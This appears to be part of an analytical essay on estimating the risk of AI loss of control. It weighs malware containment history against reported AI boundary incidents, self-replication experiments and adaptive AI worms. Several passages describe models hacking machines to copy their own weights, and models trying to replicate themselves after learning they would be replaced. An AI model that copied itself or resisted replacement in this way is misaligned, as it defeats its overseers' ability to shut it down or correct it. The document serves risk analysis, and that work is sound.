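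The messages that agents left for one another are a less obvious candidate. They influenced later runs, and on OpenAI's message board they drew in hundreds of agents. But they didn't copy themselves, and OpenAI and AISI had launched the agents that read them.

On the published evidence, these incidents were boundary failures in which no replicator got out, so none of them was a release of any kind.

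The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because not all of the activity ended through containment. AISI did contain the agents, although they had been active since July 25. Hugging Face also acted, but many of the agents had already stopped by then, and METR doesn't know why so many runs ended at once. In Anthropic's four incidents, nobody was trying to stop the model because nobody knew about the activity. Apart from PyPI's removal of the package, that activity lapsed on its own, so these incidents belong in the same category as Stuxnet after its built-in end date.

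### Zero out of four

None of Anthropic's four incidents was still going on when the company found it, so zero of the four were uncontained. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases. The exact 95% upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%, compared with 78% for two cases.

Even if slightly more than half of such incidents were uncontainable, four in a row would be contained 1 time in 20.

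The calculation assumes that the four cases were independent, which is doubtful. All of them happened in test environments from one provider, through the same kind of misconfiguration, with models from one developer running without their usual safeguards. The Next Web called this a problem in the supply chain for tests and not four separate model failures. The limit changes a good deal with the number of independent cases:

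| What counts as one case | Cases | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The shared test provider | 1 | 95% |
| Each organization (Anthropic, OpenAI, AISI) | 3 | 63% |
| Each Anthropic incident | 4 | 53% |
| Each of the six incidents | 6 | 39% |

Even the six overlap, since Mythos 5 took part in both Anthropic's and AISI's. The list also omits a Meta model that, according to The Next Web, hacked a real company during a safety test.

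If all 141,006 runs are counted as cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 47,002 on the chance that an average test run leads to an uncontained case. By coincidence, this is also the rate of incidents in the July review. The limit doesn't apply to the chance that people fail to stop a model that has already crossed a boundary, because in nearly all of those runs the model never crossed one.

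The incidents put no limit on the share of releases that are uncontainable, because none of them was a release. With zero uncontainable cases out of zero releases, any share from 0 to 100% is still possible.

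## Using the malware rate in an estimate of AI loss of control

No AI releases are on record, so anyone estimating the chance that people would fail to stop one has to use other data. The share of malware releases that were uncontainable is one candidate, but it measures something much narrower than loss of control.

### Which degree of loss of control it resembles

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control in governance documents. Only 12 gave enough detail for a rough estimate of the economic damage. The Playbook sorts events into three degrees:

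- **Deviation** does some harm but is easy to stop. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, and Stix and colleagues don't count anything below it as loss of control. One of their examples is an AI coding agent that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great harm and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually manage it. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In a typical case, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline.
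- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. This covers the other four scenarios.

The definition of an uncontainable release depends only on persistence, while the Playbook also considers severity. A release can have one without the other. PlugX spread for years without any known loss near $1.4 billion, whereas NotPetya did about $10 billion in damage and stopped spreading within a month. Neither combination could appear on the Playbook's chart, because Stix and colleagues used a single damage estimate to place each scenario on both axes. They reasoned that events that are harder to interrupt last longer and so cost more. That does not hold for these two worms, though it may for blackouts and pandemics.

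An uncontainable release therefore most closely matches bounded loss of control, but only if it also does great harm. The deadline doesn't rule out this match, since defenders who can't stop a worm within one year may still stop it within five. Nothing in the malware record resembles strict loss of control.

Whether an uncontainable AI release would count as loss of control depends on the definition. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, people lose control when they can't "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so a copy that nobody can switch off for a year would qualify. It might not qualify under the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires "no clear path to regaining control", because a slow but steady clean-up is arguably such a path.

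### Where the number goes

For loss of control that begins with an escape, the estimate has three factors:

yearly frequency = AI releases per year × chance that a release is not contained × chance that an uncontained release does great harm

Malware history can help estimate the second factor, but the first has to be estimated from evidence about AI. The third depends on what an AI system can do, and tends to do, once it is out.

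*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a release could happen. People could deploy AI worms deliberately, or an AI system could copy itself on its own initiative. The second requires both ability and inclination, and the paper's experiments measured only ability. The paper cites earlier tests of inclination. In one, over half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. In another, some models tried to copy themselves to outside servers after learning that their developers planned to replace them.

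Such tests are poor evidence of a release rate because researchers created both the pressure and the opportunity. Self-replication, as usually defined, also covers more than releases. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an AI agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. An agent that started an unrequested copy on its developer's own cluster would meet that definition, but, like the Xerox PARC worm, it would not be a release.

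The first two factors also need to refer to the same kind of event. If the malware share covers only releases that reached 1,000 machines, the frequency must also cover only AI releases that reach 1,000 machines. Otherwise the estimate treats every small escape as if it had spread that widely.

Finally, the formula covers only one route to loss of control. An AI system that runs a power grid could lock its operators out without copying itself. An analyst would have to estimate such routes separately and add them to the total.

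### The reference class problem

Any single event belongs to many reference classes, and they rarely give the same frequency. An escaped AI system would be a case of self-copying software, but also a failure of a new technology and perhaps the arrival of a more capable competitor. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses different reference classes to estimate the chance of human extinction from superhuman AI over fifty years. The estimate averages 6.7% if the class is the effect of newly capable species on other species, and 0.005% if it is other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons.

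Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) separates it into a metaphysical problem and an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of a single event could be if every class gives a different answer. Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probability as basic, so that a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. On that view, "2%, given that this is a malware release" and "10%, given that this is an AI release" don't contradict each other, even if one event fits both descriptions.

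Someone who has to make a decision still needs to know which of those conditional probabilities should guide it. Hájek concedes that this epistemological problem remains. It is the problem that matters for an AI estimate, and more calculation on the malware record won't solve it. Narrowing the reference class doesn't help much either. "Self-copying AI systems that skilled people tried to stop" would be an excellent class, but it has no known cases outside researchers' tests.

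### How similar the two kinds of replicator are

The malware record covers about four decades of real self-replicating programs and the people who tried to stop them. Many of the obstacles those defenders met had little to do with the code. Owners ignored warnings, infected USB drives lay in drawers, and most countries never authorized the removal of PlugX. The best reason to give malware some weight is that an escaped AI system would run on machines with similar owners, under similar laws.

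The first argument against using the malware rate is that an AI system would differ from most malware. It might change its methods whenever defenders blocked one, which would make containment harder. But it would also be huge and need powerful hardware, which would make containment easier, because large transfers are conspicuous and fewer machines could run the copy. The viruses that Spafford described took up at most about 4,000 bytes, while a model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, or more than 13 million times as much.

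Research from 2026 has weakened the hardware argument. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) describes an experimental worm built around a language model that runs on a single graphics processor. In 15 trials on a sealed network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 62% of them within seven days. Infected machines without a suitable processor relied on others that had one to run the model. Defenders could therefore probably disable many copies by finding the machines that ran the model, though the worm had no single point of control.

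Air and colleagues showed that a model's size doesn't prevent copying. In one trial, a 27-billion-parameter model moved across four machines in four countries in under three hours, transferring its full weights (the numbers that make up the model) each time. The researchers had made this easy by giving each target one simple weakness and no further defenses. Both experiments are evidence that AI systems can spread like worms, but neither measured how often defenders can stop one, which the malware share is supposed to estimate.

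The distinction between fixed and adaptive programs is also not clear-cut. Conficker infections kept rising for two years after the patch, so Guan and colleagues are too generous to the defenders when they write that patching a worm's fixed set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. Halstead and Righetti list Conficker among the worms that changed their code after release, and its developers did respond to the coalition's moves. Conficker, the clearest uncontainable case among the famous ones, was therefore partly adaptive, although people adapted it, and much more slowly than an AI system might.

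A developer that lost an AI system by accident would presumably help to stop it and would know how it worked. Few malware authors helped to stop their programs, although Morris tried. This advantage would disappear if somebody released the AI system deliberately.

Defenders have also improved. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of patches for widely used software now reach users within two weeks to three months. In data from 2008 to 2014, the time to reach 90% ranged from 129 to 799 days, depending on the software. Faster patching would help less against a worm that doesn't depend on particular flaws, but it is another reason to treat the old record with caution.

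### A discounted update

An analyst can use a partly relevant record by counting each past case as a fraction of a case. Statisticians call this a power prior. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 of 100 malware releases were uncontainable, and that four AI systems later copy themselves onto strangers' machines but people contain all four.

If w is the weight of each malware case, the Jeffreys prior gives:

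estimated share = (0.5 + 2w) / (1 + 100w + 4)

The table also assumes 0.5 AI releases a year, another invented figure.

| Weight of malware cases | Estimated uncontainable share | 90% interval | Uncontainable AI releases per year | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.4% | 0.6–5.2% | 0.012 | 84 years |
| One tenth | 4.7% | 0.09–15% | 0.023 | 43 years |
| Zero | 10% | 0.05–36% | 0.050 | 20 years |

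The data are the same in every row, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from the judgment of how similar AI is to malware. The intervals differ even more. At full weight the share is almost certainly at most 10%, but at zero weight it could easily be higher.

Giving the malware cases less weight raises the estimate here because the prior then counts for more, and the Jeffreys prior alone puts the share at 50%. An analyst who discounts the cases is judging only that they are less relevant, not that AI is harder to contain. An analyst who thinks AI releases would be harder to contain should make a separate adjustment for that. For example, the malware cases alone give odds of 2.5 to 98.5 that a release is uncontainable. Multiplying the odds by five, on the assumption that adaptation makes containment that much harder, gives 12.5 to 98.5, or about 11%. Someone who expects AI releases to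 be easier to contain would divide the odds instead.

The weight given to the malware record matters less as AI cases accumulate. After 24 AI releases, all contained, all three weights give an estimate of exactly 2%. After 100, the order has reversed, with full weight giving 1.2% and zero weight giving 0.5%, because the malware record now raises the estimate. Nobody should want to wait for 100 AI releases, so the judgment of how similar AI is to malware will probably matter for as long as anyone needs the estimate.

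No formula gives the right weight for the malware record in an estimate of AI loss of control. One rough check is how well the record has predicted later malware. The yearly rate of major worms fell roughly tenfold after 2004, so the early years were a poor guide to the later ones. The share of releases that were uncontainable may have been steadier than the yearly rate, but nobody has measured it. An old malware case should presumably count for less in predicting AI releases than in predicting new malware, so it is hard to defend giving the malware record full weight.

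The last two columns depend even more on the assumed number of releases. If AI releases could occur between 0.05 and 5 times a year, the estimate in the middle row would range from one uncontainable release every 430 years to one every four years. The malware record cannot narrow this hundredfold range.

### GovAI's model and survey

Halstead and Righetti rely less on a single reference class by building their estimate from parts. They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they estimate:

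expected yearly damage from the first attack = capability × willingness × damage

Capability and willingness are yearly probabilities, and willingness is conditional on the class being able to attack. The estimate combines the classes by multiplying the chances that each class does not attack and subtracting the result from 1. If two classes had a 10% and a 20% chance of attacking (illustrative figures), the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. At $10 billion per attack, the expected damage would be $2.8 billion a year.

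Halstead and Righetti used their own estimates and a small survey for the inputs. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 successful forecasters answered the first wave in mid-2025. The second wave, around the end of the year, again had 13 forecasters but only four experts. With four experts, one person changing their mind can move the median considerably. Halstead and Righetti chose people who were easy to reach and paid them an average of about $700 each.

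The experts' answers also depended on how the question was asked. The median expert's probability of a $10 billion worm in 2026, assuming no further progress in AI, implied an expected loss of $2.4 billion. When Halstead and Righetti asked for the total damage from all data-damaging worms instead, the median answer was about $15 billion. The second question also covers smaller attacks, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to cause most of the harm. They consider the higher figure implausible, partly because the historical record implies about $1 billion a year.

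This model can't replace the malware share, because it has no separate step for containment. In the model, a worm that defenders stop quickly is one that does less damage. The model would be more useful for estimating the first factor in the loss-of-control estimate, the frequency of AI releases, at least for releases that people cause deliberately. For an AI system acting on its own initiative, ability and inclination could replace capability and willingness.

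That version would need to account carefully for the number of agents, because many copies of an AI model can run at once. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that their willingness figure depends on how many attackers a class contains, and say that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to copy itself (illustrative figures), the chance that at least one would try is 63%. But agents from the same developer are unlikely to be independent, and the Hugging Face attack showed how readily they can act together.

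### Combining many reference classes

Freitas-Groff uses many reference classes rather than choosing one. The estimates fall into six groups, including past technologies, product defects and known extinction risks, but not malware. Freitas-Groff gives less weight to classes that overlap or seem less informative, then takes both an arithmetic and a geometric mean.

For human extinction over fifty years, the arithmetic mean is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.032%, a difference of more than a hundredfold. The highest estimates largely determine the arithmetic mean. Freitas-Groff calculates the geometric mean from odds. A tenfold change in an estimate's odds has the same proportional effect on that mean whether the estimate is high or low, so very low estimates pull it down strongly. With two equally weighted estimates of 10% and 0.001%, for example, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the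 geometric mean about 0.1%. An estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest value.

Some of the inputs also come mostly from a prior. The class of threatening inventions gives an average of 3.9% even though no invention has caused human extinction, because Freitas-Groff also starts from a Jeffreys prior. The zero-weight row in the malware example has the same weakness, since its 10% comes from four contained releases and the half a failure that the prior adds.

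Critics call arguments over such choices "reference-class tennis", because each side answers the other with its own favorite class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person has to accept to get a high or low estimate. The second point seems right, and is a good reason to publish the separate estimates along with any average.

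Malware couldn't simply be added as a seventh group, because the endpoints are extinction and control of resources rather than failed containment. An analyst could use the same method for containment by combining the malware share with, for example, the failure rate of campaigns to remove invasive species. The result would still depend on the weights and on the choice of average, whereas the discounted update doesn't require choosing an average.

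### When capabilities are rising

All of these methods use past cases, which may be a poor guide to systems that are quickly becoming more capable. Air and colleagues tested successive Claude models on the same task, which was to break into a machine and install a working copy of another model on it. With refusals excluded, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts. Opus 4.5 reached 16% in November, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% the following February.

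METR's risk reviews also suggest that risk has been low partly because models' capabilities were limited. In 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main doubt was that Opus 4 might be reasoning in harmful ways that the tests had missed, which it considered unlikely partly because of the model's limited capabilities. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Its best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. If that is right, a clean record so far largely reflects what models couldn't do, and it will become less informative as they improve.

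This objection applies most strongly to the release frequency, which depends directly on what AI systems can do and tend to do. It also affects the containment share, but less predictably, because defenders use AI too. Halstead and Righetti expect a better AI model to raise the risk from worms for between two weeks and three months after its release, because attackers can write exploits faster than users install patches. They consider the longer-term effect unclear.

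Halstead and Righetti answer doubts about numbers in general by arguing that the alternative is intuition, which is also biased and harder to examine. An explicit estimate shows where people disagree, and later events can prove it wrong. In their own survey, for example, respondents forecast when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop top-grade exploits. The median expert said 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos greatly improved on earlier models at this task in 2026, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates appeared conservative, a problem nobody could have noticed if the respondents had only said "not soon".

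This is a good argument for publishing a rough number, but it doesn't make the number accurate. A loss-of-control estimate should state which AI capabilities it assumes, so that people know when to redo it. A condition such as "valid for systems that can't adapt after defenders block their first method" is more useful than an expiry date, because AI may progress faster than the analyst expects.

### Double counting and famous cases

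Agreement between estimates is weaker confirmation when they rely on the same evidence. Halstead and Righetti found that some of their survey results were roughly consistent with the historical record. But the respondents had read a 16-page version of the study before answering, and the cybersecurity experts among them would have known about WannaCry and NotPetya anyway. An analyst who combined the survey with the historical rate as if they were independent would count those two attacks twice and report too narrow an interval.

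An analyst can also count the same reason twice when making adjustments. Suppose an analyst cuts the weight of the malware cases to one tenth because AI systems adapt, and then multiplies the odds by five for the same reason. Before the analyst adds any AI cases, the estimate is 25%, compared with 11% from multiplying the odds alone. Both steps are reasonable, but each needs its own justification. For instance, the analyst could discount the cases because the record is old and multiply the odds because AI systems adapt.

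A worse mistake is to use the share of uncontainable releases in a list of famous outbreaks, such as the one in five among the cases coded earlier. If people had a 20% chance of failing to contain each AI release, and there were 0.5 releases a year, we would expect an uncontainable release every ten years on average. The estimate is one every 84 years when the 100 illustrative malware releases count in full.
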